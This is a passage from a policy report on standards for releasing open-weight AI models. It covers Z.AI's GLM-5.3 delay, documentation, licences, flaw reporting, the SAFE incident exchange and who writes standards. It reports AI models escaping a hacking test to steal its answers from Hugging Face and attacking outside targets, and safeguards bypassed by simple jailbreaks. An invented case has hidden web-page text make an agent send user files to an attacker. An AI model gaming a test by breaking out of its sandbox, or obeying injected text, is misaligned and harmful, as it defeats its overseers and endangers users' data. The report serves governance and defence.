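Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI wrote its open-weight framework with Z.AI, so he is not neutral. Still, the delay was a departure for a company that usually releases quickly.

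Z.AI was open about what the model could do. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Mythos 5. Z.AI called these abilities "emergent", which is only partly accurate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. The model also improved at exploiting them, by much more than expected.

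The company disclosed much less about the evaluation that was supposed to justify release. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names several participants in the field tests that Z.AI announced at launch, including Tsinghua University and the security firm Qi An Xin. Those tests found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. These details don't establish who examined the model during the following two weeks or what they concluded. KIberblick concluded that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

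Later evidence suggests that it did little for the safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and keeps its own models closed. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check the result, and users could have removed stronger safeguards anyway.

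The better argument for the delay is that it gave defenders a short head start. Z.AI's partners had two weeks, whereas Anthropic's partners had begun work with Mythos Preview in April, more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and found over 10,000 vulnerabilities. Z.AI also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model once the weights were public.

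### What to publish with the weights

Documentation is the only part of a staged release that reaches everyone who later downloads the model. In 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2 with a model card, a short standard description of a model and its limits. A release standard should require four kinds of information, in one document or several.

| Document | Minimum contents |
|---|---|
| Model card | Version, parent model, training methods, intended uses and licence; whether the model reasons at length before answering, and how the developer monitored that reasoning |
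| Evaluation report | Results with and without safeguards, baselines, margins of error, names of outside testers, what changed during each stage, and the rule that led to release |
| Known limits | Harms nobody tested for, flaws the developer did not fix, and conditions under which the safeguards fail |
| Prohibited uses | Specific forbidden acts, whom the ban binds, and where to report a violation |

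The item on reasoning comes from Tse and colleagues. A model can work through a harmful plan in its internal reasoning and still give a harmless-looking final answer, so readers need to know whether the developer monitored the reasoning or only the answer. Tse and colleagues also cite China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which wants developers and open-source communities to specify prohibited uses and tell users what security responsibilities they take on by downloading a model.

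GLM-5.3 is an example of uneven documentation. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the hacking benchmarks in enough detail for another laboratory to attempt them, including the number of tasks, time limits and measures against cheating. But it contains no safety evaluation results, no section on known limits and no list of prohibited uses. A hospital or software company could learn from the card that the model is good at attacking software, but not how often its safeguards fail.

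Developers also have to update their documents when the model changes. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests whenever the training methods, the tools available to the model or the release mode change materially. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training, yet its ExploitBench score more than doubled. A developer that reused the GLM-5.2 assessment because the base model was unchanged would have badly underestimated the new model's capabilities. Each new stage also changes the release mode, so developers need to update the evaluation report before it begins.

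Full disclosure can aid misuse. When OpenAI published its detector for GPT-2's text, it acknowledged that the detector would also help people evade detection. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing their methods and scores but showing the most sensitive prompts and examples only to outside evaluators. They should state what they have left out, so that readers don't assume it wasn't tested.

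### What a use-restricting licence can enforce

A licence makes some of the prohibitions on use legally binding. GLM-5.3's licence permits nearly everything, including modification and sale, but restricts very large hosting businesses. According to KIberblick, a company that sells access to hosted models must pass a Z.AI security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially if it and its affiliates earned more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary open-source licence without this condition.

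Such a clause could work, because a company of that size is easy to find and has much to lose in a lawsuit. It could also lead the company to add filters that protect millions of customers. But Z.AI alone decides the scope and method of the review, and the companies subject to review are the ones best placed to compete with Z.AI's own hosted service. Smaller hosts are exempt, even if their controls are lax. A standard that relies on such clauses should require the developer to publish the review criteria in advance and apply them equally to every applicant.

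A licence has almost no effect on someone who intends to commit a crime. To enforce it, the developer would have to discover the violation, identify the person and find a court with jurisdiction over them, and by then the harm may already have happened. People also often re-upload modified copies without the original restrictions.

Contracts with approved users are somewhat stronger, since the developer knows who signed them. OpenAI wrote a non-commercial agreement for sharing GPT-2 with research partners and published it for others to reuse. But a contract still works mainly through the threat of consequences after a breach. Developers should list prohibited uses in their licences, because doing so gives honest companies clear rules and gives platforms a reason to remove offending copies. But they should not lower a model's estimated risk because its licence prohibits misuse.

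### Delays, leaks and exit tests

Every stage keeps the model from some people who would use it well. Small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software are less likely than large companies to appear on a list of trusted partners. KIberblick mentions one such maintainer, who found that a commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in their own software. Researchers who need the weights also have to wait. Zhang feared that OpenAI's example would weaken the habit of sharing that had let AI research advance so quickly.

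This objection is a good reason to choose the first users more fairly and to keep stages short. Z.AI offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, which gives defenders some of the benefit without giving them the weights. A standard could go further by requiring an open application process with places for small teams and academic researchers. Everyone else would still be at some disadvantage, so the delay is worthwhile only if the people with early access use the time well, for example by repairing flaws that the model can find.

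Model weights can leak even when a developer restricts who may download them, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Hidden marks in each copy might help trace the source of a leak, but a determined person can defeat them, and tracing a leak does not reverse it. A developer considering a gated download should therefore assume that the weights will leak.

The lack of an exit test, a rule stating what result ends a stage, is harder to excuse, because developers could write one now. Z.AI announced its approximate release date before the evaluation was finished and kept to it. The evaluation may have been thorough, but without a published exit test, outsiders cannot tell whether it was a formality. Without such a test, a developer that promises to open a model "when it is safe" can also keep it closed for years for commercial reasons without breaking its promise.

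Zhang suggested that if OpenAI had to delay, it should commit to a specific release date. That would prevent the developer from withholding the model indefinitely, but it would also oblige the developer to publish even if testers found something alarming the day before. A better rule would set a date for deciding whether to release the model. The developer would write the conditions for release in advance, along the following lines.

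| Next step | Evidence needed to proceed | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Specialists have completed the agreed tests, and the developer has fixed the serious flaws they found | The model has a dangerous ability that filters and monitoring cannot contain |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Monitoring catches an agreed share of simulated misuse | Harmful training jobs repeatedly escape notice |
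| Gated download | The worst-case score is low enough that a leak would be tolerable | The developer has no acceptable plan for a leak |
| Public weights | Outside evaluators have repeated the worst-case test, and defenders have had the agreed time to repair known flaws | A new attack raises the score above the threshold, or critical repairs are unfinished |

On the decision date, the developer would publish the result and either move to the next stage, extend the current one or stop. An extension would need a specific reason and a new decision date. After a second extension, an outside evaluator would have to confirm that the reason still applied. Missing evidence should count against moving to a gated download or public weights, because the developer cannot undo either step. The developer can accept more uncertainty at earlier stages because it can still withdraw access.

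## Studying open models and reporting flaws and incidents

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer see how people use it, and outsiders do much of the work of finding flaws that the developer's tests missed. A release standard gives these outsiders little help. They need rules for handling dangerous material, protection from lawsuits, and somewhere to report what they find.

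### Rules for research conduct

Releasing a model and studying one need separate standards. A developer cannot reverse a release, whereas researchers mostly work with models anyone can already download, and they often have to make those models more dangerous in order to study them. If drafters applied the release rules to everyone, a doctoral student would need a full worst-case evaluation before removing the refusals from a model that already has hundreds of uncensored copies online. Applying only the research rules to releases would be worse, because a developer can store its test variants carefully without having shown that its model is safe to publish.

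Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco in November 2024 to discuss openness and safety. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), conclude that openness can make AI safer by letting independent people examine models and build their own defences. The organisers already held this view, having coordinated a public letter a year earlier that called openness "an antidote not a poison".

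The working groups produced a research agenda and surveys of safety tools rather than a code of conduct, but the proceedings contain a distinction that a code could use. François and colleagues compare a system tuned for harm to a weapon, and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which people can also misuse. By that comparison, a model whose safeguards a safety researcher has removed is a weapon, even though the researcher means well. Storage rules should therefore depend on what a model can do rather than why it was made, because a thief could use it for harm.

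The precautions should also match the risk the variant adds. Restricting access to an uncensored copy of a popular model achieves little when similar copies are easy to find. A model with extra training in biology, like the one OpenAI made from gpt-oss, needs much stricter precautions. So does any variant of an unreleased model, because a leak would amount to an open release. For these, a research group should keep the weights encrypted on machines it controls, give access only to named people, log every copy and set a date for deletion. It also has to protect the by-products of training. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small file of changes that recreates the dangerous model when combined with the public weights. Training runs also save intermediate copies, and automatic backups may duplicate everything.

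Withholding the variant's weights is pointless if the group publishes the training examples and the script, because anyone can use them to rebuild it. Researchers should usually withhold specialist training data, working attack prompts, and model answers that would help someone cause serious harm. They can normally publish the general method, the scores, the computing budget, and any tests that use harmless stand-ins.

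However, withholding material can keep others from finding flaws. Qi and colleagues used the original team's code to show that TAR, the tamper-resistance method, was much weaker than it had seemed. If that team had withheld its code as too hazardous to release, developers might have continued to trust the method. Researchers should therefore offer independent testers confidential access to whatever they withhold, and say in the published paper what they left out.

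Review is most useful before a dangerous model or dataset exists. A research group should seek it before training on hazardous data, sharing an unsafe variant with another institution, or publishing a result that would make an attack much easier. The group should also pause if a model turns out to be far more capable than expected. University ethics boards mainly protect human subjects and may have nobody who can judge a fine-tuning experiment. The standard should therefore require a reviewer with technical knowledge and no stake in the publication. It should also set a deadline for the review, so that routine work on refusals is not delayed by the rare project on weapons.

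### Legal protection for testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI developers adopt a safe harbour, which is a promise of legal protection for researchers who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. The paper, written by 23 researchers, academics and artists, examined seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research*, companies often block safety research through their terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws.

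These problems mainly affect people who test hosted models. Someone who downloads the weights has no account to lose and runs the model on their own computer, but still faces legal risks. The model's licence may forbid producing the outputs they are testing for. Testing whether a model can break into someone else's network may be a crime. Some material, especially child sexual abuse imagery, is illegal to create or keep even for research.

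Existing protections cover only part of this work. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. It was less clear whether this covered people who study a model's safety or unexpected behaviour. In January the security-testing company HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour for AI research that covers such work. Adoption is voluntary, so the framework protects testers only from companies that sign up.

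A release standard could go further by requiring developers to write the protection into their licences. The licence would allow testers to remove a model's safeguards privately to test it, provided they harm nobody, store the modified models safely and report serious flaws. This would protect testers only from the developer's own claims, not from prosecutors or the owner of a server they had attacked without permission.

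### Whom to tell about a flaw

The developer of an open model cannot fix a flaw in the copies other people run. After the developer publishes a corrected version, everyone who runs the old one has to hear about it and install it. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old version has to repeat that work on the new one.

How much a report can achieve depends on the flaw. A prompt that gets past a model's refusals is of little use to an attacker who can remove them anyway, but it matters to a school that offers the model to pupils. If a malicious web page can take control of an agent, honest users are in danger and will want to act quickly. A dangerous ability that the developer's tests missed is the hardest case, because people who want to use that ability won't install a repair. Reporting it can still give defenders time to prepare and lead to a better decision about the next release.

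In the software industry, someone who finds a flaw routinely tells the maker privately and waits for a fix before making the flaw public. *FLARE-AI* (2026) explains why this practice works poorly for AI models. A model's behaviour is probabilistic, so testers often cannot clearly distinguish a system that an attacker has exploited from one that is working normally. Coordination is also harder when a flaw affects several AI systems at once.

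Testers often don't know where to send a report. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes developers with separate inboxes for different kinds of report, and organisations that ask for different information and classify harms differently. An attack that works on one model will often work on others, but reporting it to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Many people post the attack on social media instead.

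Zhu and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, to reduce this work. A tester fills in six required fields, or up to 30 if they apply, and the tool prepares a single machine-readable report for every affected developer, security body and incident database. It starts with a question about child sexual abuse material and directs people to the authorities instead of accepting the material. When the tool launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For an open model, finding everyone who should receive the report is also harder than preparing it, because some of them may be unknown.

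A standard could set the following order for telling people.

| Order | Whom to tell | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone the flaw is already harming | Disconnect the system, replace stolen passwords |
| 2 | The model's developer | Confirm the flaw and prepare a new version |
| 3 | Developers of models likely to share the flaw | Test and correct their own models |
| 4 | Companies that host the model for many customers | Add a filter or replace the model for all of them |
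| 5 | Hosting platforms and maintainers of popular derivatives | Warn users, rebuild or withdraw copies |
| 6 | The public | Update, add protection or stop using the model |

The tester should first tell small groups that can protect many people, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Companies that host the model should hear before the public does because they can add filters while the developer works on a new version. The tester should set a time limit at each step so that a developer who doesn't reply can't hold up the later reports. If attackers are already using the flaw, the tester should warn the public at once, because waiting protects nobody.

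### The Hugging Face intrusion

After an incident, the victim may not know whose model caused the harm. The July 2026 intruder entered Hugging Face through the system that processes uploaded datasets, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets, but found no evidence of changes to any public model. It closed the way in, replaced the credentials and reported the attack to the police.

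Hugging Face staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack after hosted models refused to process the evidence. They learned what the intruder had done but not who was responsible. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model had carried out the attack, or whether that model was open or closed.

On 21 July, OpenAI said that two of its models had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and taken the test's answers from Hugging Face's servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. He added that no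 "single company working in secret" would solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

In both cases, a company had run its own models and could examine the records. If someone else had used a downloaded model for the same attack, the model's developer would have had no records to check.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed system for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, drafted the proposal, and the Linux Foundation published it for comment on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential exchange that would cover both open and proprietary systems and focus on learning rather than blame.

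Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three kinds of event that would count as incidents: an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so an attack on a real company would count even if the agent mistook it for a simulation.

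Members would also report certain near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not, such as an agent trying and failing to log in to an outside server with a stolen password. Near misses reveal a weakness before it causes harm. After either kind of event, members would preserve the evidence, including prompts, the agent's recorded actions, and its permissions and credentials.

| Deadline | What a member must do |
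|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential initial report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on the repairs |

Cybersecurity Dive reports the 72-hour deadline and notes that the 30-day report is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. A company could therefore have legitimate reasons to publish late or leave things out, and readers could not easily tell whether it was doing so for those reasons or to avoid embarrassment. SAFE would look for failures that recur across the confidential reports and recommend ways to prevent them. It might also publish tests, detection rules and model configurations for others to reuse.

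The draft borrows from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots report their own mistakes. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, used it after a garbled radio message led him into restricted airspace. He argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that pilots trust the system because NASA is a public body with no power to punish them, and because prompt reporting gives them limited immunity. SAFE gives companies that report no formal legal protection. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies may become more cautious when they have damaging incidents of their own to report.

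Accascina proposes that reports stay confidential while lessons become public, with narrow and time-limited exceptions. Making the lessons public matters especially for open models, since most people who run them will never be members. A reader of his article raised the harder problem that the public learned of the summer's AI incidents only when companies chose to disclose them, whereas air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without waiting for the pilot to report it. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists.

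That record would have large gaps for open-weight models, because a criminal who runs a model privately will not join and the model's developer has no prompts or logs to preserve. Reports would have to come mainly from victims and from companies that host the models. SAFE also focuses on cyber incidents, so a release standard would need another channel for harms such as fake intimate images or dangerous help with biology.

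SAFE members would still have to make any report to governments that the law requires. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, uses "incident reporting" only for formal notices to a designated public authority. It calls the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments "information sharing", which describes SAFE better.

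The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments at the start of September 2026, and the alliance does not appear to have published a final version since. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft, so the companies whose models had caused the recent incidents would have had no duties under it.

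### What hosting platforms can do

A hosting platform can reach many people whom the developer does not know. It can remove a dangerous copy, restrict who downloads it, attach a warning to its page and alert the maintainers of its derivatives. However, ConductAtlas, which monitors terms of service, reads Hugging Face's terms as giving users a permanent licence to anything in a public repository, even if the owner later deletes it. Someone who already has a copy can therefore generally keep using it after it is removed.

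To warn the right people, a platform has to know which models descend from which. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to work this out for all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They read the fields in which uploaders name a base model, searched model cards for links and phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and looked for name endings that mark compressed copies. This produced 1,033,781 connections between models.

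The researchers checked the links in 417 repositories against the judgement of a language model. About 94% of the links they found were correct, and they found about 94% of the links that existed. When a model had no parent, they correctly identified this only 69% of the time. The method depends on what uploaders disclose, so it can miss a derivative whose maker hides its origin.

Xu and colleagues used this family tree to study what happens to ethical restrictions on use. They started with 1,916 original models that carried such restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps, where a step might be fine-tuning, compressing or merging a model. The share of descendants that still publicly showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. After *h* steps it was therefore roughly

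2^(−*h*/1.31)

which gives about 20% after three steps and 2.5% after seven. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all lost most of their restrictions in this way.

A missing notice makes a legal obligation hard to discover, even though the obligation still applies. The researchers therefore measured how many descendants had enough clear public evidence for an outsider to assess which terms applied. Only 38% did after one step. The share was above half at some of the next three steps, then fell to 26% after six and 9% after seven. Missing information was the main reason outsiders could not assess the terms. Merging models added a smaller problem. Makers gave permissive licences to 6.6% of merged models that combined restricted and unrestricted parents, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents were all restricted.

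Most popular models have no visible restriction to pass on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses. Alibaba has such a policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither their model cards nor their licences mention it. More popular models were no better documented than others.

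Platforms could fix some of this. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which a model with no stated licence inherits its ancestors' terms. When the rule covered fewer than half of these models, at least 80% of descendants still became impossible to assess at seven steps. Many families had no ancestor with clear terms to inherit. A second rule, which required every model it covered to declare its terms, moved that point to about 8.5 steps when it covered half the models and about 20 when it covered three quarters, though the last estimate was very uncertain. Part of this gain is artificial, because the simulation assigned restrictive terms to models whose families had none. Assigned terms make a model's formal status clear but don't establish what its maker intended.

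Knowing a model's parent matters more for reporting flaws than knowing its licence. A platform could require uploaders to name every parent or declare that there is none, and use the answers to send warnings automatically. These warnings would still miss some connected models because, as Chae and colleagues point out, developers often train models on text that other models generated and rarely disclose this in a standard way. A model trained this way may inherit a flaw without containing any of the other model's weights.

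### One flaw from discovery to the last user

The following case is invented. A company publishes the weights of a model called Heron. Five months later, a university researcher finds that when Heron works as an agent, a sentence hidden in a web page can make it send the user's files to the page's owner.

The university's lawyers take a week to decide that she can safely report the flaw, because Heron's licence forbids using it to steal data and her test did that with dummy files on her own computer. Heron's model card gives only a sales address, so she spends another day finding someone who handles security. She suspects that two rival models were trained on Heron's output and have the same flaw, but their cards do not describe their training data, so she has to test them herself.

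The developer confirms the flaw on day 12 and tells the four companies that host Heron for most of its users. The companies block the hidden sentence within two days. On day 30 the developer publishes a corrected version, and the hosting platform alerts the maintainers of 600 derivatives listed as based on Heron.

One of them maintains a version of Heron for medical offices. She can no longer afford to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model, so she puts a warning on her model's page. Months earlier, someone had merged her model with another and uploaded the result under a new name without listing either parent model. The platform doesn't alert that person or the one who later made a compressed copy of the merged model. Comparing the models' weights might have revealed the connection, but nobody had a reason to compare them.

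A small software company has built the compressed copy into an appointment system for clinics. When the researcher publishes her findings on day 45, the company's staff see the news but do not recognise the name Heron. Attackers also see the news, and on day 60 a malicious page takes patient records from a clinic that uses the system. The clinic reports it as an ordinary data theft. Nobody connects the theft with Heron, because neither the clinic nor the software company belongs to SAFE and the system kept no record of the agent's actions.

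If the platform had required the merged model's uploader to list the models it was made from, the warning could have appeared on the compressed copy's page. The software company would still have needed to record where its model came from and check that page for updates. A standard could require companies that sell products built on open models to do both, and to pass warnings on to their customers. Heron's developer could not have warned the software company or the clinic directly, because it did not know they existed.

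## Choosing who writes the standard and who checks compliance

A rule that companies must pass warnings on to their customers has no effect until someone with enough authority writes it and someone else checks that developers follow it. Open-weight models have neither an authoritative rule-writer nor an independent checker. Özcan and colleagues observed in July 2025 that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. They added that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows its own safety framework, or whether the framework works. Meta, for example, had released its newest open models without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

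### Five kinds of author

| Author | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Reach | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers acting together | Best knowledge of how models work | Low | Weeks | Members only | Peer pressure, expulsion |
| Open-source foundation | Strong in software security, weaker in biology | Neutral between companies, but favours openness | Months | Worldwide, through volunteers and member companies | Can set conditions for its own projects |
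| Multi-stakeholder body | Broad | Mixed, depending on who pays | Months | International but uneven | Almost none |
| Formal standards organisation | Experts whom companies and countries nominate | Strong rules, but large firms can send more people | Years | Widest | None until buyers or laws require the standard |
| Government institute | Can draw on secret knowledge of weapons | Separate from companies, not from national policy | Months to a year | One country | Strongest, if the law supports it |

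No candidate for writing the standard does well on every criterion. Those that work quickly depend on the companies they would regulate, and the slower ones may finish after the models they had in mind are out of date.

### Companies and open-source foundations

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which drafted the SAFE incident exchange, began as a group of companies. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, launched it on 27 July 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 founding partners, including the foundation itself, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Eight days later there were more than 120, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

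The members have mostly contributed software. NVIDIA supplied a research framework that makes an AI agent's actions easier to test and trace, and a scanner that checks models for data leaks and jailbreaks. Microsoft supplied a system in which several agents look for software bugs and debate whether each one is real. Such tools can make a large difference. In tests by the security company CrowdStrike, false-positive rates were near 80% with a general-purpose setup and about 20% with one designed for security work, using comparable models. But the tools protect the systems around a model, and SAFE deals with incidents. The alliance has not yet offered a rule for deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

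Its organisation drew criticism at once. Alan Shimel, who runs the technology publisher Techstrong, wrote in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Needs One Open Home* (2026) that NVIDIA had announced no public charter, independent board, technical steering committee, membership structure or transparent funding model. He warned that the alliance would depend on a single corporate sponsor, the kind of dependence it was meant to prevent. An earlier industry group shows that companies can settle these matters at the start. According to Neowin's *Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google and others form Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)*, that coalition, whose founding sponsors included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, planned a governing board and a technical steering committee when it launched in 2024.

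On 2 September NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, which hosts many of the world's largest open-source projects. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) expected companies to contribute more readily once NVIDIA no longer seemed to control the work. That is probably right, but the change of host doesn't by itself address Shimel's list. On its home page, the Open Secure AI Alliance invites organisations to join and comment on SAFE, but the page doesn't name a charter or a board.

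The foundation's neutrality is also limited. It can referee fairly between NVIDIA and Cisco, but it has already taken a side on whether governments should restrict open models by signing an industry letter in July that urged policymakers to encourage open models. It was franker than NVIDIA about the dangers, though, writing that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". NVIDIA accepted in its launch post, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, that people can misuse open models, but called those risks "not unique to open systems".

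The alliance's membership is a bigger obstacle to writing a release standard. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most experience testing dangerous models, stayed out. NVIDIA's expanded list of partners also omits DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, the Chinese laboratories that publish most of the capable open models.

A community project can also influence standards without issuing its own. Volunteers at OWASP, a software-security non-profit, maintain a public guide to AI threats and countermeasures and contribute it to the work of official bodies. OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* gives the aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". This approach suits a group with expertise but no authority, and it avoids adding another competing document.

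### Multi-stakeholder guidance and formal standards

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. In April 2024 it held a workshop with GitHub on open models, and in July it published *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. The guidance divides duties among the developers who provide a model, the adapters who modify it, the services that host it, and the deployers who build applications on it.

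Release standards often place every duty on the original developer, even though that developer loses control of the model on the day of release. This division fixes that fault. In the invented Heron case, four parties could each have taken a precaution that the others could not: the developer, the person who merged two models, the hosting platform and the software company. A drafter can use these four roles as headings and write each duty under whoever can carry it out.

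The Partnership's weakness is that its advice isn't binding. Large technology companies founded it in 2016, and the digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes. Advice from a mixed group is useful for drafting a standard, but a volunteer who merges models at home may never hear of it.

Formal organisations have the opposite problem. The United States and China both belong to ISO, where each member country has one vote, so it is one of the few places where experts from the two countries can agree on a text. But ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, by which time a model released when the work began would be several generations old.

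The best-known result so far is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to assign responsibility, assess risks and correct mistakes, and an outside body can certify that it does so. Certification does not measure how well any model resists fine-tuning. A certified developer could follow its own procedures and still publish a dangerous model because those procedures set the limit too high.

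Europe has tried both routes. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards supporting the AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring software. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. For general-purpose models, independent experts instead drafted the voluntary code of practice in about ten months. The code acknowledges that developers cannot easily monitor open models after release, so it puts more weight on safeguards before release and on documentation for later users. The drafting was fast because it had a small group of named authors and a legal deadline, and drafters elsewhere could copy both.

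### Government institutes and China's framework

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, is part of NIST. In July 2024, under its earlier name, it published draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. After public comment, it released a second draft in January 2025 that gave more attention to marginal risk and to open models. Supporters of open release had asked for such changes, so the consultation affected the guidance.

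CAISI can also test a published model without anyone's permission. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The comparison was informative, but for open-weight models, test results after fine-tuning matter more. The Commerce Secretary presented the findings as a warning against relying on foreign AI, which gave Chinese developers a reason to dismiss them.

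An institute can be good at testing models and still have no standard to test them against. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese models must meet the same standards as American ones, but points out that no detailed safety standards for American models existed yet.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has moved faster. It published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, a year after version 2.0 and two years after the first. According to the official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee worked under the guidance of the national internet regulator. The drafters included one of the regulator's technical centres as well as research institutes and companies.

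Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, including the risk that a defect in a base model can spread to everything people build on it. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) compares the weaknesses of closed and open models. With closed models, the company alone designs the safety mechanisms, the rules are opaque, outsiders struggle to audit them, and users cannot adjust them. With open models, people can remove or bypass the mechanisms, and nobody can repair every copy at once. Western drafters on either side of the debate could accept that description.

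The committee also keeps up with events. Its framework describes models that broke out of a test environment into a real outside system to improve their scores, which closely matches the July attack on Hugging Face. It gives separate guidance to model developers, application builders, operators and users, and sets out principles for grading risks. The framework is guidance, but developers in China have good reason to follow advice that their regulator supervised.

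The document is independent of companies but still political. Its list of supply-chain risks includes certain countries' use of export controls to obstruct others' development. The concern may be sincere, but an American laboratory is unlikely to adopt a text that includes it. Foreign drafters can easily borrow the technical parts and leave out the rest, since the text has a full English translation.

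These strengths are a reason to split the work. Government institutes are best placed to set thresholds for biological and cyber danger, because they can use knowledge that nobody should publish. An open-source foundation could maintain the rules on documentation, derivatives and reporting, and change them every few months. ISO could later adopt whatever had stayed stable and worked in practice. Two or more governments would set different thresholds for some time, but developers could report their results against each one, which would at least make the differences visible.

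### Forms of checking and what they cost

| Form of checking | What happens | Cost and usual payer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The developer states that it complied | Staff time; the developer | Outsiders cannot tell whether it is true |
| Published evidence | The developer publishes its methods, scores and margins of error | The tests and the writing; the developer | Readers see only the tests the developer chose |
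| Third-party audit | An outside evaluator repeats or inspects the tests | Fees, computing and secure access to the weights; usually the developer | The auditor may want to be hired again |
| Certification | An outside body confirms that the developer meets the standard and returns regularly | An audit, preparation and repeat visits; the developer | It may cover the company's procedures and not the model |
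| Government testing | A public institute tests the model | Public money, plus delay for the developer | Few institutes, limited staff, national interests |

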